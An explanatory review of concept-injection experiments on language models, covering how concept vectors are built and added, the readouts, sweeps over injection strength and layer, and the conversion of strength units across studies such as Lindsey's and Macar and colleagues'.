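# Steering strength and layer sweeps in concept injection readouts

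## How is a concept injected into a language model, and how is it read back?

Concept injection is a technique for testing what a language model can report about its own internal state. An experimenter finds the pattern of numbers inside the model that goes with a concept, such as bread, and adds that pattern to the model's internal activity while the model processes text about something else. The experimenter then tries to recover "bread", usually by asking the model. Because the experimenter chose the concept, they know the correct answer, which they don't when they ask a model ordinary questions about its thoughts. The technique grew out of activation steering, which makes the same kind of addition to change a model's behaviour, and most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026. Their results depend heavily on how strongly the experimenter injects the concept and at which of the model's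 layers.

### Layers, the residual stream and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it based on that token and all the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector for the last token. It then adds the predicted token to the text and repeats the process until it has written a whole answer.

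In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. In Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model often used in this literature, an activation has 5,376 numbers and the stream runs through 62 layers. Researchers give the location of an injection either as a layer number or as a depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 37 of 62 is at a depth of 0.60.

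Because the layers communicate by addition, an experimenter can add a vector too, which is called steering. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used steering to check their vectors before the main experiment. When they added a "cat" vector during generation, their model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, started talking about cats unprompted. This kind of steering shows that a vector influences what the model writes. Concept injection adds a vector in the same way, but tests whether the model can correctly report that the vector is there.

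### Lindsey's procedure

Most later experiments copy the design of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models first published online in 2025.

The first step is to make the concept vector. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}", with the target word in the slot, and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. At that point the model has processed the whole request and is about to write about the word. Lindsey then recorded the same thing for 100 baseline words (desks, jackets, gondolas, laughter and so on) and took the mean. Subtracting the mean strips out whatever all such requests have in common, such as their grammar and the fact that an answer is due:

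$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} a_b$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation for the target word, and each $a_b$ is the activation for a baseline word. The main experiments used 50 target words, including dust, origami, sadness and bread.

A short scripted conversation follows. The user says they are a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials. The model's scripted reply is "Ok." The user then announces Trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The target word does not appear in the script.

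From the line break just before "Trial 1" until the end of the answer, Lindsey added the concept vector to the residual stream at one chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this formula, $h$ is the model's original activation, $v$ is the concept vector, and $\alpha$ is the injection strength. If activations had only three numbers, with $h = (3, 1, 2)$ and $v = (0, 4, 0)$, an injection at $\alpha = 2$ would give $h' = (3, 9, 2)$. The layers above the injection layer then process $h'$ as if the model had produced it. Lindsey recorded and injected each vector at the same layer, so moving to another layer changes both the vector and where it is injected.

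The formula does not specify the strength $\alpha$ or the layer. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced roughly evenly through the model, with 50 trials for each combination. Testing a grid of settings like this is called a sweep, and the settings where a readout meets a stated success criterion are its working range.

Experimenters also choose where in the text to inject the vector. In Lindsey's design, the vector is present at every token of the answer, so it keeps pushing the model towards the concept word while the model is supposed to be reporting on it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the vector only while the model processed an earlier exchange, and removed it before asking the question. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them later, and in their experiment the injection can affect the answer only through those stored results.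 By contrast, in *Did I See It or Think It?*, a study by Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) of models that take images as well as text, the "thought" injections start at the tokens that open the model's turn, so the concept is absent while the model reads the question.

### Two answers and the rules for grading them

In one successful trial, Lindsey injected "constellations" into Claude Opus 4.1 at strength 2. The model first reported an injected thought, then named constellations, including Orion and the Big Dipper, and added that nothing in the conversation gave a reason to think about stars. In a failed trial with "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm and undisturbed, so the vector had plainly affected the output even though the report was wrong. Even at its best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on only about 20% of trials.

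Successful answers often include descriptions of sudden awareness or of a thought that feels artificially placed. Lindsey treats these descriptions as possible embellishment because the experiment can check only the claim of an injection (detection) and the name of the concept (identification).

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent and affirm an injected thought before naming the right concept or something close to it. With "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, one answer denied any injection, described the model's state as feeling like its typical amphitheaters, broke off, and only then affirmed an injected thought about amphitheaters. The grading rules reject an answer like that, as well as any answer whose first word is the concept.

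The reason lies in what Lindsey means by introspection, which has four conditions:

- *Accuracy:* the model's description of its internal state must be true.
- *Grounding:* the description must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- *Internality:* the causal path must run inside the model and not through text that the model has already written.
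- *Metacognitive representation:* the model must have registered internally that it is in the state, before or during the report, and not merely have turned an impulse into words.

The experimenter can check the first two criteria, at least for the bare claim and the concept word, because they know the injected state and caused it. The rule about order is meant to ensure internality, because in the "amphitheaters" case the model could have inferred the answer from its own strange sentence.

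The fourth condition is the hardest to show, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly. The yes-or-no question tests it indirectly. If a vector makes the word "love" more likely, a model that has begun "I am thinking about" will finish with "love" whether or not it has recognised anything, but making "love" more likely does not by itself produce a "yes". Whether a "yes" is much safer evidence of recognition is in dispute. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that in small models injection made "yes" more likely regardless of the question.

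### Other ways to read the concept back

To answer the open question, the model has to volunteer a claim that its training may discourage, find the word for the injected concept, and phrase both so that a grader accepts them. Other readouts require only some of these steps.

*One-word naming* doesn't require the model to claim that it noticed an injected thought. In a second experiment, Lindsey injected the vector over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, asked what word the model thought about when reading that line, and told it to answer immediately. The model could write any word. A grader then picked the closest match to that word from a list of the injected concept and nine random others, so an unrelated answer would have a 10% chance of being counted as correct. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had the model fill in three fields: the main object in the image, yes or no for an injected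 thought, and one word for the thought. A program compared the meaning of that last word with each of the study's 150 concepts and counted a match if the injected concept was closest, so the chance rate was 0.7%. Their main score also requires a "yes" in the second field and no mention of the concept in the first.

In a *forced choice* the right word is already in the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed nine concepts by number, asked for a number, and read off the probability that the model gave to each digit. They repeated every trial with the list in five different orders, so that a preference for some position in the list would average out. Their score is the mutual information between the injected concept $X$ and the chosen one $Y$:

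$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice is zero if the two are unrelated and reaches $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if each choice reveals the injected concept with certainty. A high score doesn't mean the choices are correct, because a model that always chose "truth" for an injected "death" and "death" for an injected "truth" would score as high as one that got both right. Interpreting the score therefore also requires checking which concept the model chose for each injection.

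*Forced identification* lets the model name the concept in its own words but fixes the yes-or-no answer in advance. Experimenters do this by writing the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling) and letting it continue. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and graded only the concept that followed. They regard this as the less interesting half of the task. It is unsurprising that a model can write "bread" after a "bread" direction is added at a late layer, whereas detection requires it to recognise that its internal state does not fit the context.

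An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can do without a written answer altogether. The *log-probability* readout compares how likely the target word $w$ is as the next token with and without the injection:

$$\Delta = \log p(w \mid \text{prompt, injection}) - \log p(w \mid \text{prompt})$$

If a word's probability rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, $\Delta \approx 4.6$ in natural logarithms, although the model would still almost never write the word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives an example of reading the next token directly, using ranks instead of log-probabilities. Its two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, carry a memory state from token to token, and the concept is injected into that state rather than the residual stream. When the injected concept was lightning, both models ranked "lightning" first among all next tokens after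 a prefilled opening that affirmed an injected thought. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other. Across all targets, the right word ranked first in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron.

The same readout works for detection if the target word is "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that, under their plainest prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Detecting that difference from sampled answers would take about 20,000 answers per condition. Probabilities also suit sweeps because they change smoothly where written answers switch abruptly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) plots next-token probabilities against $\alpha$ for a range of models, concepts and layers.

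The *logit lens* looks inside the stack. A model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step to the activation $h^{\ell}$ at a middle layer $\ell$:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{\ell})$$

The result is a list of the words that the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the lens to look for a "yes" in the middle layers of a model whose final answer was "no". Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) note in *Patchscopes* that such projections onto the vocabulary become much less accurate in early layers and are often hard to interpret. In an injection experiment, a lens placed at or just above the injection layer may also succeed trivially, by picking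 up only the vector that the experimenter has just added.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed *Patchscopes* as a more expressive alternative. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and copies an activation. A second prompt asks for a meaning and contains a placeholder, as in "Tell me facts about X". When the model reaches the placeholder at a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation there with the copied one and lets the model continue. Hussein and colleagues took the activation at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from each layer of a 40-layer model in turn. They patched it into a list of names with short descriptions, with the placeholder as the final name, and the model wrote a description to match. Descriptions from the first few layers were often wrong, but they generally began to identify Diana somewhere in the first twenty. For concept injection, the copied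 activation would already contain the concept vector. Lindsey does not count this family of methods as introspection, because the model interprets the activation without any awareness that it is examining its own state. That doesn't matter if the aim is only to check whether the information is there to be reported.

### Four rates

Macar and colleagues define the four rates that most comparisons need:

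- detection rate = P(detect | injection)
- false-positive rate = P(detect | no injection)
- joint detect-and-name rate = P(detect and identify | injection)
- forced identification rate = P(identify | prefilled opening and injection)

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials with an injection and 100 control trials without one, and grades the answers as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Injected trials | Control trials |
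|---|---|---|
| Claims an injection, names the right concept | 25 | 0 |
| Claims an injection, names a wrong concept or none | 15 | 2 |
| Denies an injection | 45 | 98 |
| Incoherent | 15 | 0 |

The detection rate is (25 + 15)/100 = 40%, the false-positive rate is 2/100 = 2%, and the joint rate is 25/100 = 25%. For forced identification, the experimenter repeats the 100 injected trials with the prefilled opening. If 60 of the continuations name the concept, the forced identification rate is 60%. The gap between 60% and 25% is unsurprising, because with the prefilled opening the model also names the concept in some trials where it would otherwise have denied the injection.

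A detection rate should be read alongside the false-positive rate. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-3-27B, which had not been trained as an assistant, claimed an injection on about 40% of injected trials at moderate strengths but also on 42.3% of control trials, so the 40% is not evidence of detection. The number of control trials also matters. The production models Lindsey tested (the versions released to customers) gave no false positives in 100 trials, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

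Papers also differ, less obviously, in how they count incoherent answers. Macar and colleagues instruct their grader to count an incoherent answer as no detection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, leave incoherent answers out of the denominator. Their grader sorts answers first by coherence, then by whether they claim a detection, and then by whether the concept is right, wrong or vague. On the invented numbers, their method changes 40% to 40/85, or 47%, which is a small difference. But at a strength where 90 of 100 answers are garbled and 5 of the remaining 10 claim an injection, counting the garbled answers gives 5% and excluding them gives 50%, so the two curves over a sweep will diverge where the injection is strongest.

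### The settings and the claim

The choice of injection layer can greatly change how well a model appears to locate an injection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the base model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. A random guess would be right 11.1% of the time. With a vector four times as long as a typical activation, the model picked the right sentence in 37.7% of trials when the injection was at layer 6 and in 89.6% when it was at layer 0. The model, question and relative strength were the same in both cases, so a researcher who tested only layer 6 would have reported a much weaker ability than one who tested only layer 0.

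Researchers normally deal with this by testing a grid of strengths and layers and reporting the best combination. That is reasonable if choosing the strength and layer is like focusing a microscope, which has to be done before anyone can see what is on the slide. But a search over many settings can also find the one combination where an injection happens to produce answers that look like self-knowledge, and nobody tunes the strength and layer of a model's ordinary internal states before asking about them. If the reports are correct only when the experimenter has chosen both settings well, it is unclear how far they support the claim that a model can report its internal states.

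## Which sweeps have been run, and can their strength values be compared?

One study of Gemma-3-27B found that injection works best at a strength of 4, and another found 0.2. A study of a Qwen model used 20. These values differ mostly because the studies use different units. In a common unit, the two Gemma values differ by less than a factor of two. Converting them requires the length of the concept vector and the length of the activation it is added to.

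### The sweeps side by side

Most of the experiments in the table below appeared in the previous section, but two are new. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added the vector to Llama 3.1 8B only over the words of a chosen sentence. In one task, the model is asked whether it detected an injected thought in that sentence, and answers yes or no. In another, it reads ten numbered sentences and has to pick the one that received the vector. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the vector to a single token. Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the model must answer with the label of the altered one or with "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so no grader has to interpret the text.

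| Study | Model | Layers | Strengths | Unit | Tokens injected | Concepts | Readout | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude models | Evenly spaced, first to last | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Multiple of raw vector | From just before "Trial 1" to end of answer | 50 | Claims an injection, then names it | Opus 4.1: about two-thirds depth; 2 and 4 nearly tied |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | Through the 62-layer stack | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Multiple of raw vector | As in Lindsey's design | 500 | Claims an injection and names it | Layer 37, strength 4 |
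| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 15 (20 to 90) | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 6 | Multiple of raw vector | As in Lindsey's design | 821 | Detection and naming, graded separately | Averaged over strengths: layer 30 for detection, 70 for naming |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 8 (20 to 90) | 9 values, 3 to 11 | Multiple of raw vector | As in Lindsey's design | 821 | Same | Averaged over strengths 7 to 10: layer 30 for both |
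| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21 to 42 of 64, all at once | 20 only | One strength at every layer | Earlier exchange only | 9 | Probability of "yes"; choice from a list | No sweep |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 (0 to 30) | 1 to 5 | Multiple of unit-length vector | One sentence | 10 | Yes or no | Layer 0, strength 5 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 (0 to 20) | 7 values, 2 to 20 | Multiple of unit-length vector | One sentence of ten | 10 | Number of the sentence | Layer 2, strength 5 |
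| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B; Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma-3-12B | Every layer | 1 to 8 | Fraction of activation's length | One token of ten | 1,000 | Label of the token, or "none" | Layer 3, strength 3; layer 0, strength 6; layer 0, strength 5 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 7 (21 to 41) | 5, including 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | Fraction of activation's length | Start of the model's turn to end of answer | 50, then 100 held out | Object seen, yes or no, name of thought | Layer 37, strength 0.2 |
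| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Five other vision-language models | 7 depths each | 5 each | Fraction of activation's length | Same | Same 50 for choosing | Same | Layers 18 to 21; strength 0.8, or 1.3 in one model |

The best setting in each row is only the best of those tried. Lindsey doubled the strength at every step, so a true optimum near 3 could show up as a tie between 2 and 4, which is roughly the result for Claude Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald's strengths for Qwen3-235B start at 3.5 and span less than a factor of two, so that sweep cannot show where injection becomes too weak to work. For Llama, they tried nine strengths and kept the four at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and detection peaked at 25% or more, so the layer averages come from strengths they chose partly because they worked.

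Zou and colleagues ran the densest grid, with 1,000 injected trials at each of 256 to 384 settings per model. They ranked settings by how often the model named the right position. In two of their three models, the top-ranked setting was at layer 0, the earliest layer on the grid. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead fixed a single setting in advance, based on earlier evidence that middle layers process concepts. Their experiment can show that an injection is readable at that setting, but not what range of settings would work.

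### Units of strength

Every study that injects at a single layer adds a vector of some length to an activation of some length. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.) The studies differ in what $\alpha$ multiplies. If $\|v\|$ is the length of the raw concept vector and $\|h\|$ is the length of the activation, then

$$\text{added length} = \alpha_{\text{raw}}\,\|v\| = \alpha_{\text{unit}} = \alpha_{\text{rel}}\,\|h\|$$

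Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Lederman and Mahowald multiply the raw difference vector by the strength without normalizing it first, so a strength of 1 adds the same difference that the word itself made when the model was about to write about it. Because raw vectors vary in length, the same strength adds more for some concepts than for others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the raw vectors at layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B have a mean length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982. At strength 4, the added vector has a length of about 14,700 for a concept one standard deviation below the mean and about 22,600 for a concept one standard deviation above it. These differences mattered little for which concepts the model detected. The rank correlation between vector length and detection rate was −0.15, so concepts with longer vectors were detected slightly less often.

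Hahami et al. first rescale each vector to length 1, so $\alpha$ is the added length for every concept. Zou et al. and Khezresmaeilzadeh et al. also rescale to length 1, but then multiply by the length of the activation at each injected token, so $\alpha$ is the relative strength.

Suppose that an activation has length 50 and the raw concept vector has length 10. Injecting the raw vector with a multiplier of 2 adds a vector of length 20. The same injection has a strength of 20 as a multiple of the unit-length vector, and a relative strength of 20/50 = 0.4. For this activation, "$\alpha = 2$" in three different papers could therefore mean adding a vector of length 20, 2 or 100, depending on whether $\alpha$ is a multiple of the raw vector, a multiple of the unit-length vector or a relative strength.

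Relative strength is usually the most informative of these units because most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. If the concept vector is at right angles to the activation, a relative strength of 0.2, the best setting for Gemma-3-27B in Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' sweep, turns the activation by about 11 degrees and leaves its direction nearly unchanged. A relative strength of 5, the best setting for the smaller Gemma-3-12B in Zou and colleagues' sweep, turns it by about 79 degrees, so it points nearly along the concept vector, though only at one token.

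The equation does not apply to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' strength of 20, because they add a vector at each of 22 consecutive layers. Each layer has its own vector, the main direction in which activations differ between prompts about the concept and neutral ones. Software for finding such directions normally returns them at length 1. With vectors of that length, the 22 additions would sum to a length of 440 if the vectors all pointed the same way, and to about 94 if they were all at right angles. These sums also ignore what the layers do between additions. From the second layer onwards, each vector is added to a stream that the earlier additions have already changed.

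### When a layer sweep is also a strength sweep

Comparing layers at a fixed $\alpha$, the obvious method, also changes the size of the injection when the vectors are raw. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured both lengths in Gemma-3-27B, and the last two columns below are calculated by dividing their measurements.

| Layer | Activation length | Raw vector length | Relative strength at a raw multiple of 4 | Raw multiple needed for a relative strength of 0.2 |
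|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16,343 | 289 | 0.07 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 35,450 | 663 | 0.07 | 10.7 |
| 29 | 47,856 | 1,242 | 0.10 | 7.7 |
| 33 | 45,314 | 2,394 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| 37 | 51,617 | 4,064 | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| 41 | 51,138 | 5,784 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

Between layers 21 and 41, the raw vectors become twenty times as long, while the activations only triple. A sweep that holds the raw multiple at 4 therefore raises the relative strength more than sixfold. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' own experiment, the model usually missed injections at a relative strength of 0.1, and strengths of 0.4 and above could break the required answer format. The fixed-multiple sweep would therefore start too weak and end too strong with $\alpha$ unchanged. It could produce a peak somewhere between layers 30 and 39 even if the choice of layer made no difference.

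Unit-length vectors have the reverse problem. The added length stays the same while the activations grow, so in Gemma-3-27B the relative strength would fall to a third between layers 21 and 41. This could partly explain why Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B can locate an injection only in early layers. If Llama's activations also lengthen with depth, the injections in later layers were weaker in relative terms. The accuracies they highlight may reflect this, since they come at strength 5 for layers 2 and 3 but at strength 8 for layer 4. Activation growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Zou and colleagues used relative strengths on the same model, tried every layer, and still found that their version of the task worked best at layer 0.

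For any sweep that uses raw or unit-length vectors, the activation lengths at each layer would show whether a peak follows the layer or the relative strength. An experimenter could then repeat the sweep with the relative strength held constant. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for Gemma-3-27B and found no successes at layer 21 and a peak at layer 37, so depth matters in that model even when relative strength doesn't change. Lindsey's sweep of Claude Opus 4.1 used raw vectors at a fixed strength of 2, so its peak at about two-thirds depth could follow either the layer or the relative strength. Finding out which would require the lengths of both the vectors and the activations at each of Claude's layers.

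Even when the lengths of both the vector and the activation are known, equal relative strengths can have different effects. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that the useful range of strengths is about five times higher in Qwen3.5-35B than in Gemma-3-27B. They attribute this to a few extremely large numbers in Gemma's activations, which account for much of an activation's length. A vector a fifth as long as the activation can therefore be large compared with all the other numbers. Qwen's activations lack these outliers, so the same relative strength has a weaker effect.

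### How many tokens receive the vector

A strength value describes the addition at one token, and the studies inject at anything from one token to a whole conversation turn plus the answer. A crude measure of the total dose adds up the relative strength over every injected token and layer:

$$D = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{tokens}} \alpha_{\text{rel}}$$

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues inject at a relative strength of 0.2 on the four tokens that open Gemma's turn and on every token it generates. For a 20-token answer, the dose (relative strength times number of tokens) is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8. If they started before the question, as Lindsey does, the injection would cover another 60 tokens of their prompt and the dose would rise to 16.8. For Gemma-3-12B, Zou and colleagues inject at a relative strength of 5 on one token, for a dose of 5. That is close to the 4.8 in the first case, but the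 injection is 25 times as strong at that token.

The sum predicts the model's behavior poorly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried both placements on Gemma-3-27B at a strength of 0.2. Starting the injection before the question raised the rate of correct reports from 8.0% to 18.7% at layer 33, but lowered it from 34.7% to 28.0% at layer 37. The extra tokens also made random vectors far more disruptive, with at most 2% of answers keeping the required format. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the longer span raised the rate at which the model reported random vectors as injected thoughts from 9% to as much as 25%.

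Results depend on which tokens receive the vector as well as how many. Lederman and Mahowald repeated their Qwen3-235B sweep with the injection stopping at the end of the user's turn. Detection rates barely changed. Mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections at layer 50 and above, but did not fall significantly for those at layers 20 to 40. So at the higher layers, much of the naming depends on injection while the model is writing its answer. Longer answers also receive more of this injection, so two trials at the same setting can differ in total dose. Experimenters can fix the number of injected tokens in advance by injecting only into an earlier exchange, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do, or into one sentence or token of the prompt.

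### Which comparisons hold

Within one study, strengths can always be compared if they were applied at the same layer and over the same span. They can also be compared across layers if they are relative, or if the study gives both lengths so that a reader can convert them.

Strength values can be compared between studies only when the model, layer, unit and span all match. Among the studies in the table, this happens once. Besides Gemma, Macar and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B at layer 75 with a raw multiple of 4, a setting that is also on Lederman and Mahowald's grid. Comparing the two results would still require counting incoherent answers in the same way, which matters here because Lederman and Mahowald saw coherence dip sharply between layers 65 and 75. Even relative strengths are not comparable across model families, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues explicitly warn against comparing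 them. Depth is easier to compare than strength because it is the same quantity in every model, although a layer peak found with a fixed raw multiple may partly reflect strength.

Comparing strengths given in different units requires the same model and both lengths, and Gemma-3-27B is the case where these are available. Macar and colleagues' raw multiple of 4 at layer 37 is a relative strength of 0.31 using Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' measurement of the raw vectors, or 0.36 using Macar and colleagues' own. The other strengths Macar and colleagues tried are roughly 0.08, 0.17 and 0.7. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' best value, 0.2, falls between raw multiples of 2 and 4, a range Macar and colleagues did not test. The remaining difference could come from that untested range, from the shorter span, or from the strict three-field answer format, which penalises strong injections.

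Both groups chose layer 37, although they used different units and readouts and only one showed the model a grey image. The match is a little less exact than it looks, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested layers 33, 37 and 41 but none in between. Like Macar and colleagues, they built their vectors with Lindsey's method, so the agreement shows only that layer 37 suits such vectors in this one model.

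## What happens to the answers as the injection gets stronger?

When an experimenter strengthens an injection step by step, keeping the model, layer and unit fixed, the model at first denies that anything was injected. At moderate strengths it sometimes reports the injection and names the concept. At higher strengths it writes about the concept instead of answering the question, and eventually its text becomes incoherent. Success rates therefore rise and then fall, but the strength at which they start to fall and how steeply they fall depend on how the graders treat incoherent answers.

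### From denial to garbled text

Lindsey reports that at low strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 typically denies noticing an injected concept, much as it does on control trials. The concept may be too weak for the model to notice.

Denials also occur at strengths where the vector visibly changes the text, as in the "ocean" answer about calm and undisturbed water. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives three subtler examples from Gemma-3-27B, in which the model denied any injected thought. With "irony" injected, it went on to compare itself to a character in a philosophical joke. With "mirrors", it wrote about the limits of self-perception, and with "silk", it wrote nothing related to silk. At the strength that worked best for the model overall, it never reported any of these concepts in 100 trials each. For "irony" at least, the vector was strong enough to affect the answer, so a weak injection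 alone doesn't explain the denial.

At strength 2, Opus 4.1 reports some of the injected concepts. When "dust" was injected, it said it noticed something unusual, described a sense of dust that felt artificially prominent, and concluded that it detected an injected thought. It was less confident with "secrecy", suggesting concealment or privacy but adding that this might just be its own reflection on the task.

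When Lindsey injected "dust" more strongly, the model described a faint speck of dust, as though it could see one, instead of reporting a thought. Given "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, apparently losing track of what it is. Given "poetry", it talked about poetry instead of answering the question. Lindsey calls this "brain damage", though the sentences are still mostly grammatical. At even higher strengths, the output is often garbled.

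Lindsey's list of failures leaves out claiming an injection but naming the wrong concept, which is common in other models. In Lederman and Mahowald's main sweep, Qwen3-235B did this 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of those cases the wrong concept was "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. All these answers are failures by Lindsey's criterion but count as successes if only detection is measured. A strength that is good for detection is evidently not always good for naming. In Qwen, "apple" made up more than 85% of the wrong guesses at strengths 5 and 6 in layers 20 to 35, the settings Lederman and Mahowald chose for a follow-up experiment on the timing of detection and naming.

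The sequence is only a tendency. At the same strength, Gemma denied having an injected thought with "silk", denied it with "irony" but in words that reflected the concept, and claimed an injected thought on every trial with "garlic".

### Success rates by strength

Opus 4.1 succeeded most often at strengths 2 and 4. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each combination of strength and layer, so the best success rate of about 20% is about 10 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. That is too few trials to tell whether strength 2 or 4 is better.

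The useful strength also varied by concept. Some concepts went unreported at strengths that worked for others, and Lindsey regards these misses as more genuine failures than those at very low strengths. Choosing the best strength separately for each concept would inflate the results. If a concept had a 10% chance of success at each of four strengths, an experimenter who tried each strength once and kept the best result would record a success 34% of the time.

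Macar and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B on 500 concepts, injected at layer 37 with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The detection rate rose from 10.8% at strength 2 to about 38% at strength 4. The joint detect-and-name rate was 4.6% at strength 2 and highest at strength 4. When the model detected an injection, it named the right concept 46.9% of the time for rarely detected concepts and 66.1% of the time for the most reliably detected ones, which implies a joint rate of roughly 18% to 25% at strength 4. There were no false positives.

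In a comment under the post on *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the authors explain that coherent claims of detection become rarer at high strengths, while forced identification, in which the model is asked to name the concept after a prefilled "yes", improves as strength increases.

Detection rates vary widely between concepts. At strength 4, Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials and 63 on none. Few concepts were near the average of 38%. The average could rise smoothly with strength even if each concept has its own fairly sharp threshold, because concepts would cross their thresholds at different strengths. Macar and colleagues ruled out differences in vector length as the explanation for the variation between concepts.

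Two other versions of Gemma have quite different curves. The base model claims an injection about as often without one as with one. Its detection rate stayed between 39.5% and 41.7% at strengths 1 to 4, as one would expect if its claims had nothing to do with the injection. For the other version, an "abliterated" model, Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. They suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states.

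Changing how readily the model refuses also changed which strengths were useful. The ordinary assistant did best at strength 4, but Macar and colleagues compared it with the abliterated model at strength 2 because the abliterated model's answers became less coherent at higher strengths. At strength 2, the abliterated model had a detection rate of 63.8%, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary assistant, and a joint rate of 24.1%, compared with 4.6%. Abliteration also raised the false-positive rate from zero to 7.3%.

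### Random vectors of the same length

Any large enough disturbance might make a model say that something is wrong. To test this, Lindsey injected random vectors, which do not represent a chosen concept, and matched their lengths to those of concept vectors. Opus 4.1 did not report an injection until the random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, when it reported one on 9 of 100 trials.

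Concept vectors worked best at a half or a quarter of that length. The test for them was also harder, because the model had to name the concept, whereas a random vector has no correct name. So vector length alone cannot explain the successes. Still, the model made 9 claims in 100 trials with random vectors and none in 100 control trials, so a long enough random vector does sometimes have an effect.

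Lindsey also subtracted the concept vectors instead of adding them. At strength 4, the subtracted vectors were about as effective as the originals, although the opposite of "dust minus the average of 100 other words" has no obvious meaning. For both the random and the subtracted vectors, the words the model named, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made these words up but thinks it may still have detected a disturbance.

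Models differ in how much more often they claim an injection with concept vectors than with random ones. In the experiments by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, at a relative strength of 0.2, Gemma-3-27B claimed an injection on 44.7% of trials with concept vectors and on none of the 150 trials with random vectors. At a relative strength of 0.8, Qwen3-VL-8B claimed an injection on 61.3% of concept trials and 9.3% of random trials. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the figures were 30.0% and 21.3%, so most of its claims could be reactions to any disturbance rather than to the concept.

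The gap can also disappear within one model if the injection goes to different tokens. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added vectors at high strength to the 256 tokens Gemma uses to represent a picture, the model reported an injection on 50% of trials with concept vectors made from text and on 49% with random vectors, and it never named the concept. A vector that represents "pizza" when added to the tokens of an answer apparently does not represent it when added to the tokens of an image.

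### When the model claims to see the concept

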